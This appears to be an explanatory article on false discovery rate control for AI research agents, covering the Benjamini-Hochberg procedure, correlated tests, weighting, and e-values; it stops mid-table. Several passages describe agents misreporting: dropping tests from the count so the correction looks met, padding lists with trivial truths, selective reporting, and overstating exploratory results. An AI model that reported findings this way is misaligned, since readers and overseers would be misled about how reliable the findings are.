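# Controlling false discoveries when AI systems generate scientific hypotheses

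## Why testing many hypotheses produces false findings

A false discovery is a reported effect that does not exist. Measurements vary by chance, so a test will sometimes show an effect where there is none, and running many tests will produce many such results. Geneticists face this problem when they test thousands of genes in one experiment, as do drug developers when they screen large sets of chemicals. Since the 1990s, statisticians have developed methods that limit the share of false findings in a long list of results. The best known is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure of 1995.

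AI research agents raise the same problem at a larger scale. These agents use a language model to propose hypotheses, write and run the analyses, and report conclusions. Some do only part of that work. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), requires only that the system, rather than a human, choose the next action within at least one stage of research. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) imagines an agent that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight at the usual 5% threshold. Even if all two thousand are wrong, about a hundred will look significant.

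False findings do more harm when hypotheses are harder to check. In mathematics, a program can often verify a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a false lead can occupy a laboratory for weeks. Cory-Wright argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that the bottleneck in research has moved from generating ideas to verifying them, and that no single framework can verify every kind of scientific claim. Filtering hypotheses statistically before they reach the laboratory would ease some of this bottleneck, provided the method fits what the agents actually do.

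### From proposal to report

An AI agent might be asked to find markers for a disease using blood measurements from people with and without it. The agent proposes hypotheses, chooses data and an analysis for each, tests them, and reports its findings. Each step removes some hypotheses but can let false ones through.

When proposing hypotheses, the agent lists many candidate markers and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A language model often does the ranking, and it tends to be lenient. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated hypotheses that models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. The scientists scored weak ideas harshly, while language models given the same rubric placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale.

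Next the agent decides which patients to exclude, which outcome to use and whether to adjust for age. It may try several versions of the analysis and keep one. A marker that fails under the first version can pass under the fifth, and the fifth result alone doesn't show that the other four were tried. This step can also introduce leakage, where the generated code reads the validation data while it is still tuning a model. The later test then appears to give strong evidence whether or not the finding is true, and as Sargsyan points out, no correction for the number of tests can fix that.

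The test compares each result with a threshold and discards those that miss it. Some false markers pass by chance, even if the earlier steps introduced no errors.

Finally, the agent selects results for its write-up. Ding and colleagues warn that a claim in a finished manuscript may rest on a result picked afterwards from many attempts. A reader who sees three significant markers needs to know whether the agent tested three or three thousand, but the write-up usually omits that number. Of the four steps, only the test has an error probability chosen in advance. The error rates from lenient ranking, retries and selective reporting are unknown unless someone measures them.

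### Three kinds of output

The agent can output an association in data, a candidate predicted to have some property, or a claim in free text. Each type of output needs a different filter for false findings.

An association is a claim such as "this protein is higher in patients". Its obvious opposite is that the protein level and the disease are unrelated, and a standard test can compare the two claims.

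A candidate is a molecule, gene or material that a model predicts will behave in a certain way. The model gives it a score, which may have no known error rate, and a laboratory later tests the prediction. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, screened the designs by computer, and selected 1,320 for outside laboratories to make and test. The laboratories confirmed 354 as binders, about 27%. Although that is above the 10 to 15% typical of the field, almost three in four designs failed.

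A free-text claim usually offers a mechanism, for example that a protein rises because dying cells release it. Such a claim combines several statements, and there may be no single test for all of them. Evaluators of one AI scientist, *Kosmos* (2025), therefore split claims up and checked each kind differently. They reran the analysis for claims about data and searched the literature for claims about prior work. For interpretations, they judged only whether the results had been read accurately and did no new analysis.

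One announcement can mix these kinds of claim, and people then argue about different ones. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reported that AI agents searching DNA data had found an enzyme system with repeats reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. The system's function is still unknown, so the agents had found an association (a repeating pattern around a known enzyme) but no mechanism. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, relays one biologist's complaint that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what they do. Another biologist said his team had already found the pattern. His objection is about novelty, which statistical error rates don't measure.

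### The error rates

A *null hypothesis* is the statement that the proposed effect is absent. If the statement is correct it is a *true null*, and there is nothing to find. A test turns the data into a *p-value*, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if the null is true. The p-value is *valid* if, for a true null,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

A true null gives a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Suppose an analyst reports every hypothesis whose p-value is at or below a threshold α. Reporting a hypothesis whose null is true is a *Type I error*. If the p-values are valid, the probability of this error is at most α for each true null. *Power* is the probability of reporting a real effect. It is written 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the effect.

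Choosing among several analyses can make a p-value invalid. If the agent runs five independent analyses of a true null and keeps the smallest p-value, that value falls at or below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23%. The number still looks like a p-value, but it no longer satisfies the inequality above.

With many hypotheses the errors need counting together. The *family* is the full set of *m* hypotheses tested, including those that nobody reports. Let *R* be the number of discoveries, meaning hypotheses reported as supported, and *V* the number of those discoveries that are true nulls. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false discovery:

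FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

For *m* independent true nulls, each with exactly a 5% chance of passing, this is 1 − 0.95^*m*: 64% for twenty tests and more than 99% for a hundred. The *false discovery proportion* is the false share of one particular list,

FDP = V / max(R, 1),

where the maximum only serves to make the proportion 0 when the list is empty. The *false discovery rate* is its average over repetitions of the whole procedure:

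FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) explains why it controls the average FDP. Limiting the FDP of every list would be preferable but is impossible, because if all the nulls are true, a single discovery makes the FDP 1. The average can differ greatly from the FDP of any one list. For example, when no effects are real, a procedure with an FDR of exactly 5% reports nothing in 19 out of 20 runs, on average, and every discovery in the remaining run is false. The FDR equals the FWER in this case, and is equal to it or smaller when some effects are real.

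### The arithmetic of base rates

If an agent reports every result with p ≤ 0.05, the share of its findings that are false can be far higher than 5%. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) calculates this share for 1,000 tests with power 0.8, where the hypothesized effect exists in 100 cases. The tests detect 80 of those effects. Of the 900 hypotheses with no effect, 5%, or 45, also pass. The agent therefore reports 125 findings, of which 36% are false, even though every test was valid.

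Now suppose only 10 of the thousand hypotheses are true. The tests detect 8 of them, but about 50 of the 990 false hypotheses also pass, so 86% of the positive results are false.

| True hypotheses among 1,000 | True findings | False findings | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If π is the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true, the general expression is

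false share ≈ α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π].

(Strictly, this is a ratio of two averages, while the FDR is the average of a ratio, but the difference is small for a thousand tests.) The test rejects 5% of true nulls on average, but 36% of the findings in the list are false. That share depends on π, which the test does not control, and on power. Colquhoun notes that power around 0.5 is common in published work. With 100 true hypotheses, that would leave 50 true findings against the same 45 false ones.

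Nobody knows π, the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, for a real research programme. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called Colquhoun's 10% wholly unrealistic for experimental science, but admitted that they did not know the true value either. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that "false-positive rate" might have been a better name for the 36%, since "false discovery rate" was already used in work on multiple testing. The dispute over 10% matters less for an agent that searches widely, because π can then be far lower. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, considers a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a 5% significance threshold, a variant with a significant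 result has roughly a 0.12% chance of affecting that risk.

Cheap computing tends to lower the share of tested hypotheses that are true. *Controlling false discoveries in large-scale experimentation* (Zrnic, 2019) observes that researchers with plenty of data test far-fetched ideas because they can, whereas five percent of the true nulls would be a negligible number if most tested hypotheses were real effects. If the agent with 100 true hypotheses among its first thousand proposes nine thousand more, and only another 100 of these are true, it finds 160 real effects instead of 80. But it also reports 490 false ones, and the false share of its reported findings rises from 36% to 75%.

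Retries and selective reporting raise the share of findings that are false. Ioannidis models them with a quantity *u*, the share of otherwise negative analyses that are reported as findings anyway. With *u* = 0.1, the case with 100 true hypotheses produces 82 true findings and about 130 false ones, so 61% of the findings are false.

The quality of the proposals matters as much as the quality of the test, and it varies widely. In Anthropic's protein design campaign, 90% of the designs for one target bound, but none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed binder. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) compared agents on inferring mechanisms from observations. On one of the benchmark's measures, AutoDiscovery, a system built for scientific discovery, scored 27.5% on easy tasks and 27.1% on hard ones, while the coding agent Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored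 47.1% and 35.8%. Bao and colleagues found that scientists predict that an expected effect is absent in only 0.8% of papers, and that all 26 models in the study did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists made that prediction, no model did. If those scientists were right, a model that predicts the expected effect adds one more true null to the family of hypotheses being tested.

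### Screening and single decisions

A stricter threshold removes false findings and loses true ones with them. How strict to be depends on what happens to the list.

In the earlier example, 100 of the thousand hypotheses are true, and we now assume a two-sided test on a normally distributed statistic. The simplest way to hold the FWER at 5% is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00005 for each. This excludes almost all false findings, but the tests now detect only about 10 of the 100 real effects. A threshold near 0.002 yields about 39 real effects and 2 false ones, so just under 5% of the findings are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds such a threshold without knowing π. For a laboratory that will test every entry again, the second list is plainly better, because it adds 29 real effects and leads to only two wasted experiments. Benjamini and Hochberg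 gave this reason for using the FDR in screening, for example of chemicals for drug development, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase.

The FWER suits decisions that a single error can spoil. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing several new treatments with a standard one, then choosing one of those that test as better. If one of the "better" treatments is a false discovery, it may be the one that patients get. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) likewise assigns the FWER to accepting a new medical treatment and the FDR to exploratory work. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* develops an intermediate choice, which limits the probability of *k* or more false discoveries. That would suit a laboratory whose budget allows for a fixed number of failures.

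Exploratory research often turns into a decision about a single finding. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) treats choosing among results as a legitimate part of generating hypotheses. But a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5% is an average over whole lists of findings. If a company picks the most surprising finding from such a list for a clinical trial, it can't assume that finding has only a 5% chance of being false, because surprising findings are often the least likely to be true to begin with. The company needs to test that hypothesis again on data it didn't use to choose it.

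## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and the list it needs

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes a list of p-values and a target level α, and returns the hypotheses to report. If the p-values are valid and independent, and the list includes every test, the false discovery rate is at most α. An agent can run the procedure with one line of code, but it is much harder to supply a list for which this guarantee holds.

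### The procedure

For *m* hypotheses, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th smallest p-value the threshold α*k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Report the hypotheses with the *k* smallest p-values, or nothing if no p-value meets its threshold.

Suppose an agent has tested ten candidate markers for a disease, and α is 0.1.

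| Rank *k* | p-value | Threshold | Meets it? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | no | no |

The procedure reports six markers, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so it compares every p-value with 0.01 and reports only two markers.

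The fourth marker is reported because the procedure chooses one cutoff for the whole list. At a cutoff *t*, at most *mt* true nulls pass on average. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that dividing *mt* by the number of p-values that pass gives a cautious estimate of the share of reported markers that are false discoveries. At a cutoff of 0.041, the estimate is 0.41/4, slightly over 10%. At 0.06, it is 0.6/6, exactly 10%. The procedure takes the largest cutoff with an estimate of at most α. Whether a marker is reported therefore depends on the other markers. If the fifth and sixth p-values had both been 0.07, the procedure would have reported only three markers.

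The procedure can also yield many more discoveries than stricter methods on real data. Hemerik applied it at the 5% level to 279 p-values from property sales and got 58 discoveries. Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's that also controls the family-wise error rate, gave 36.

### Why it works for independent tests

Wang (2022) gives a short proof in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*. It considers one true null, with p-value *p*, and defines *r* as the number of discoveries the procedure would make if *p* were replaced with 0. The procedure reports this null exactly when *p* ≤ α*r*/*m*, in which case it makes *r* discoveries in total. The null therefore adds 1/*r* to the false discovery proportion if it is reported and nothing otherwise.

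The number *r* depends only on the other p-values. If the tests are independent, knowing *r* doesn't change the distribution of *p*, so the probability that *p* ≤ α*r*/*m* is at most α*r*/*m*. The average contribution of this null is therefore at most

(α*r*/*m*) × (1/*r*) = α/*m*.

The *r* cancels, so it doesn't matter how many discoveries there are. Adding up the contributions of all *m*₀ true nulls gives

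FDR ≤ α*m*₀/*m*.

The false discovery rate is at most 4.5% when 900 of a thousand hypotheses are true nulls and α = 5%. The proof assumes valid, independent p-values and an *m* that counts every test.

### Correlated tests

An agent's tests are rarely independent. If the agent measures a hundred proteins in the same patients, an unusual group of patients can shift many of the results together.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the same bound holds under a form of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls). To define it, call a set *A* of possible p-value lists *increasing* if raising any p-values in a list from *A* always gives another list in *A*. PRDS requires that, for every true null *i* and every increasing set *A*,

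P((p₁, …, p_*m*) ∈ *A* | p_*i* ≤ *x*) never falls as *x* rises.

Roughly, a low p-value for a true null must not make high p-values in other tests more likely. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) gives a common case that meets this condition. The tests are one-sided, meaning each looks for an effect in one direction only, their statistics are normally distributed, and no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other test's statistic.

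Agents often don't know the direction of an effect in advance, so they use two-sided tests. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also controlled the false discovery rate for correlated two-sided tests on normal data. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and a shared random factor pushes the test statistics of the nulls and the real effects in opposite directions. At a level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

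That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* shows that the worst-case ratio of the false discovery rate to the level has no upper limit as the level shrinks. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that a low enough level still keeps the false discovery rate below any chosen target, however many tests there are. For two-sided tests at level α, the false discovery rate is at most *u*(1 + ln(1/*u*)), where *u* is 2.718 times α. This bound is loose, since it allows a rate of about 40% at α = 5%, and guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires an α of about 0.32%.

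The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction covers every kind of dependence. It runs the same procedure with α divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.

For 1,000 tests this sum is about 7.5, so a level of 5% becomes 0.67%. The cost in missed effects is high. Take the agent from the previous section that tests a thousand hypotheses, 100 of them true. The ordinary procedure finds about 39 of the real effects, the corrected one about 13, and Bonferroni about 10. For the ten markers above, the corrected procedure reports only one, fewer than Bonferroni. Even so, at a 5% target it is less strict than Wei's bound until the number of tests passes about three million. (Wang also proves that e-BH, a version of the procedure for e-values, needs no such correction.)

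For correlations of the size found in real data, the correction may control the wrong quantity, because it limits the average false share across many lists and the share in a single list can be far from that average. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 two-sided tests with 90% true nulls at a level of 10%, which should give an average false share of 9%. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average stayed at about 9%, but the standard deviation between lists rose from about 1 percentage point to about 5. An agent that analyses one dataset gets one list, and its false share could easily be 4% or 14%. Sun also proposes a way to estimate the false share of a particular list. Over 1,000 realistic datasets, the estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with the true share.

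### Estimating the share of true nulls

When the tests are independent and *m*₀ of the *m* null hypotheses are true, the false discovery rate is at most α*m*₀/*m*, so the procedure is stricter than necessary when many of the nulls are false. If an agent knew that half its nulls were true, it could run the procedure at 2α and still keep the false discovery rate at or below α.

The statistician John Storey proposed estimating the share of true nulls from the large p-values. For true nulls, p-values typically spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real effects mostly produce small ones. The p-values above some cutoff λ therefore come mainly from true nulls, and the estimated share is

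(number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)*m*).

Two of the ten markers have p-values above 0.5, so the estimate is 2/(0.5 × 10), or 40%. This is little more than a guess with so few tests. The estimate is more reliable when there are thousands, but an agent that searches widely gains little from it. If only 1% of its hypotheses are true, even a perfect estimate would raise the level from 5% to just 5.05%.

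### Using plausibility scores as weights

The basic procedure treats every hypothesis alike. A weighted version makes it easier for hypotheses with stronger prior support to pass. Each hypothesis gets a non-negative weight, and the weights must sum to *m*. The procedure divides each p-value by its weight and then continues as usual. *scikit-covtest* (2026), a Python library of statistical tests, includes both this version and Storey's estimate.

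The agent could set these weights using a language model's plausibility scores. If the model rates 100 of 1,000 hypotheses as promising, the agent could give each of those a weight of 5 and each of the other 900 a weight of 5/9. A p-value of 0.004 would then count as 0.0008 for a promising hypothesis and 0.0072 for any other.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad. In the proof above, a true null with weight *w* contributes at most α*w*/*m* instead of α/*m*, and the total is still at most α because the weights sum to *m*. Bad scores do reduce power, since real effects with low weights become harder to detect. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) proves a similar result for online testing, where hypotheses arrive one at a time. Scores that barely differ, like the lenient ratings that Bao and colleagues found, would make all the weights close to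 1, so the weighting would have little effect.

But the weights must not depend on the data being tested. An agent that saw the p-values first could give the entire weight *m* to the hypothesis with the smallest one. The procedure would then report that hypothesis whenever its p-value was at most α, which is almost certain among a thousand independent true nulls. A subtler version of this problem arises if the model learned from a paper that analysed the same dataset, because its plausibility scores may then partly reflect the data being tested.

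### Tests missing from the list

An agent that leaves tests out of the list makes *m* too small and the thresholds too high. Suppose the agent with 100 true hypotheses among a thousand saves only the results with p ≤ 0.05, which are 80 real effects and 45 false ones, and applies the procedure to those 125 at the 5% level. The largest p-value has a threshold of 0.05 × 125/125 = 0.05, which it is certain to meet, so the procedure reports all 125. The agent could truthfully write that it had applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, even though 36% of its findings are false.

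*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a computational biologist's experience with an AI agent that tested hypotheses on genetic data. The agent often went straight to running large numbers of tests and emphasized the results that passed strict filters, when it should have presented the analyses as exploratory.

The remedy is to record every test. The procedure never selects a result with a p-value above α, so the agent can discard larger p-values as long as it counts them. With *m* = 1,000 instead of 125, the list shrinks to about 39 real effects and 2 false ones. Storey's estimate of the share of true nulls, however, needs the large p-values themselves. If the agent has discarded them, the estimate is zero and the correction becomes even looser.

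Relying on the agent to record every test is risky, so Sargsyan's software keeps the record itself. A single function runs each test, computes its threshold and updates the error budget, and discoveries can be reported only through that function. The software uses an online method because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires all the p-values before it can classify any result as a discovery. In Sargsyan's simulation of two thousand hypotheses, testing each at a fixed threshold of 5% gave a false discovery rate of 41%. Even a complete record of formal tests omits the informal comparisons an agent makes when it looks at the data to choose an analysis.

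### Picking findings from a corrected list

The false discovery rate describes the whole list of discoveries, but people rarely use all of it. In *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018) consider the case where researchers test a genetic marker against thousands of disease codes, arranged from general to specific. When the results include both a general disease and a specific form of it, researchers often keep only the specific one. In a small example, this filter doubles the share of false discoveries from 1/6 to 1/3. Specific claims are more often false because a marker unrelated to a whole group of diseases is also unrelated to every disease in it.

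Findings near the cutoff are also more likely to be false than the average finding on the list. In the example with 39 real effects and 2 false ones, about 5% of the list is false, but a hypothesis with a p-value at the cutoff of 0.002 has about a 14% chance of being a true null. *A minimally adaptive Support Line procedure* (2026) concerns the *boundary FDR*, the probability that the last hypothesis on the list is a true null.

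Controlling the family-wise error rate avoids the problem, since a list with no false discoveries has none in any part of it, but it misses many real effects. If researchers can state their filter in advance, they can use Focused BH, a procedure from Katsevich and colleagues that misses fewer. It estimates the false share at each cutoff by dividing *mt* by the number of discoveries that survive the filter, instead of the number that pass the cutoff.

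For example, suppose the first six markers form three pairs, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the second marker in each pair is the more specific claim. The filter drops a general claim if its specific partner also passes. At the cutoff of 0.06, three claims remain, and the estimated false share is 0.6/3, or 20%. Focused BH lowers the cutoff to 0.012, where markers 2 and 3 remain and the estimate is 0.12/2, or 6%. Katsevich and colleagues proved that the method controls the false discovery rate of the filtered list under PRDS if raising the cutoff never reduces the number of claims left after filtering. If the tests are independent, the method also controls the rate for some other filters.

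Often nobody can state the filter in advance, because a scientist reads the list and picks whatever looks interesting. Hemerik describes a method that allows this by giving a minimum number of real effects for every possible subset of the hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − α, these minimums are all correct at once.

The method first tests, for each set of hypotheses, whether every hypothesis in the set could be a true null. One suitable test, due to Simes, rejects this possibility if the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, run on the set alone, would report at least one discovery. For any subset the scientist chooses, the upper limit on the number of true nulls is the largest number of its members that appear together in a set the test did not reject. These limits can fail only if the test wrongly rejects the set of all true nulls, which has probability at most α when the p-values are independent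 or PRDS. Because all the limits hold unless this one error occurs, the scientist can examine as many subsets as they like.

For the ten markers, this gives 90% confidence that the first three are all real. It does not guarantee that even one of the fourth, fifth and sixth is real, although the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also reported them.

The bounds can be much more informative in larger datasets. Hemerik applied them to 4,088 p-values from data on riboflavin production. A standard method for controlling the family-wise error rate yielded 54 discoveries. The new bounds showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 104 of the hypotheses had real effects, including at least 90 of the 100 with the smallest p-values. But they added nothing on the property sales data. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) develops similar bounds that hold under any dependence between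 the tests.

### Padding the list with safe truths

The false discovery rate counts every discovery equally, whether it is trivial or novel. Suppose an agent reports 90 trivial truths, such as that smokers have more nicotine by-products in their blood, and 10 novel claims. If all the novel claims are false, still only 10% of the list is false.

Adding trivial truths to the list also lets more false claims pass. If an agent tests a thousand novel hypotheses that are all false, using independent tests and a level of 10%, the procedure reports nothing in at least nine runs out of ten. Now suppose the agent adds 90 trivial truths with tiny p-values. The procedure then makes at least 90 discoveries, so the cutoff is at least 0.1 × 90/1,090, or about 0.008. In a typical run, about nine of the false hypotheses now pass. The false discovery rate is still below 10%, as the theorem guarantees.

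An agent can pad the list without intending to, because a language model asked for hypotheses will readily propose well-known effects. Near-duplicates of one strong result also pad the list.

One remedy is to put novel claims in their own family and run the procedure on each family separately. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares how human and machine writing varies over time, runs it separately on families of 20 tests each. In the example above, separate families would mean that the list of novel claims is again empty in at least nine runs out of ten. The agent has to assign hypotheses to families before testing them, because otherwise it could move a weak novel claim into the family of trivial truths.

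Separate families bring back the subset problem if readers see only the families that produced discoveries. If twenty families contain no real effects and each is tested at 5%, on average one will still produce a list of discoveries, all of them false. The same happens when twenty agents search separately and only those with findings report back.

Another remedy is to give important discoveries more weight in the error rate. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes *penalty weights* that do this, along with methods that control the weighted rate for independent tests. If each novel claim counts nine times as much as a trivial one, the list of 90 trivial truths and 10 false novelties is 50% false by weight, far above a 10% target. Someone still has to judge how much each claim matters, and *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (2015) requires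 that these judgements come from knowledge of the field, not from the observed results.

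## E-values and error budgets for hypotheses that arrive in sequence

Researchers need every p-value before they can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and its guarantee depends on how the tests are correlated. AI research agents often break both conditions. They propose hypotheses one after another, test many of them on the same data, and collect more data when a result looks promising. *E-values* are a measure of evidence that allows for correlated tests and early stopping. *Online* procedures set a threshold for each hypothesis when it arrives. This flexibility usually reduces statistical power.

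### Betting against the null

An e-value is the payoff of a bet against the null hypothesis. The agent stakes 1 unit and gets back an amount *e*, which depends on the data and is never negative. If the null is true, the payoff must average at most 1:

E[*e*] ≤ 1.

Nobody can expect to profit by betting against a true null hypothesis, so a large payoff is evidence that the null is false. In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) measure the strength of that evidence by the size of the payoff.

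A true null rarely produces a payoff of 1/α or more. If *e* is at least 1/α, then α*e* is at least 1, and otherwise α*e* is at least 0. So α*e* is never smaller than a variable that equals 1 when *e* reaches 1/α and 0 when it doesn't. Taking averages gives

P(*e* ≥ 1/α) ≤ αE[*e*] ≤ α.

An agent that reports a hypothesis only when *e* is at least 20 therefore makes a Type I error with probability at most 5%.

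The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the data under a specific alternative by their probability under the null. For a normally distributed statistic *x* with variance 1, a null mean of 0 and an alternative mean of δ, it is

*e* = exp(δ*x* − δ²/2).

Suppose the agent bets on δ = 2.8, the effect size that the tests in the earlier examples detect 80% of the time. A result of *x* = 2.8 multiplies its stake by about 50, while a result of *x* = 1 multiplies it by 0.33, a loss of two-thirds. If the agent had bet on δ = 5 instead, the result of 2.8 would have multiplied its stake by only 4.5. A poor guess at the effect reduces power, but the multiplier still averages 1 under the null.

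### Multiplying evidence and stopping early

An agent can reinvest its winnings. Suppose the first experiment pays *e*₁ and the agent stakes all of it on a second experiment. If the second bet averages at most 1 under the null whatever happened in the first, then

E[*e*₁*e*₂] = E[*e*₁ × E[*e*₂ | *e*₁]] ≤ E[*e*₁] ≤ 1.

The product is therefore also an e-value. Three experiments with e-values of 3 are each weak evidence, but their product is 27, which is enough to report the hypothesis at the 5% level. P-values are harder to combine. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that a p-value of 0.1 is difficult to use in a later study if scientists ran that study because of the first result.

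Multiplying e-values fails when both bets use the same data. For example, a bet that pays 20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise pays 1 on average, but multiplying it by itself gives a payoff of 400 with probability 5%, which averages 20. The mean of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on one another. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) notes that unknown dependence typically arises when analysts reuse data for several hypotheses.

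Reinvesting also lets the agent stop whenever it likes. Suppose its wealth starts at 1. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, use sequences called *e-processes*, for which the average wealth under the null is at most 1 at any stopping time. The decision to stop may depend on all the data so far, but not on future data. One such rule is to stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, so the chance under the null that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An agent can therefore check the result after every patient, stop early, or recruit more patients after a near miss.

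An ordinary p-value offers no such protection against repeated looks, because its guarantee covers only one look at a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. Suppose the null is true and the agent tests at the 5% level after each new batch of patients, stopping at the first significant result. It reports a false effect about 14% of the time with five equal batches and about 19% of the time with ten. If it can keep adding batches indefinitely, it is certain to report a false effect eventually.

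### Converting p-values

Most statistical software produces p-values, but an agent can convert them. Let *f* be a function that never increases as *p* rises. A valid p-value from a true null is, at worst, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of *f*(*p*) is at most the area under *f*. Any such function with an area of at most 1 therefore turns p-values into e-values. Vovk and Wang give a simple family of these converters,

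*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

The integral of κ*p*^(κ−1) is *p*^κ, which rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does, so the area is 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes *e* = 0.5/√*p*.

The agent must fix κ before it sees the p-value, because choosing it afterward breaks the guarantee. For *p* = 0.01, the best κ in hindsight would give an e-value of 8. Averaging the formula over all κ avoids the choice and gives a valid e-value of about 4.5.

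Converting a p-value to an e-value loses a lot of evidence. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2, and the agent needs a p-value of 0.000625 to reach an e-value of 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example in which a slightly different converter, *p*^(−1/2) − 1, turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9. The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, so converting back gives a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11.

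Vovk and Wang explain the difference between p-values and e-values in terms of budgets. A p-value has a separate budget for each significance level, so under the null it can be below 0.05 with probability 5% and also below 0.01 with probability 1%. An e-value has a single budget of 1 for all outcomes, so one that equals 20 with probability 5% has used the whole budget and can't be larger for stronger data. A function that converts p-values to e-values has to spread this budget over every p-value that might occur. In *POPPER*, Jin (2025) still has agents convert p-values, after finding that the language models of the time were good at computing valid p-values but not at producing e-values directly.

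### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their e-BH procedure sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*), and reports the *k* hypotheses with the largest e-values.

The false discovery rate is at most α for any dependence between the tests, and the proof is short. If the procedure reports *R* hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least *m*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*e*/*m*. As in the proof for p-values, each reported true null adds 1/*R* to the false discovery proportion. The contribution of any true null is therefore never more than α*e*/*m*, which averages at most α/*m*. Adding up the *m*₀ true nulls gives

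FDR ≤ α*m*₀/*m*.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the variables are correlated, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence. Small errors in the e-values weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the e-values average 1.1 under the null instead of 1, the false discovery rate is at most 1.1α.

The same proof applies when a scientist picks findings from the list, because it requires only that each of the *R* reported hypotheses has an e-value of at least *m*/(α*R*). The scientist can drop findings for any reason, provided those that remain meet the condition for the shorter list. With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, a list of four requires e-values of at least 25, and cutting it to two raises the requirement to 50.

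The ten disease markers in the previous section illustrate this drawback. The table shows the results of converting their p-values to e-values with κ = 0.5 and applying e-BH at level 0.1.

| Rank *k* | p-value | e-value | e-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 15.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 5.6 | 50 |
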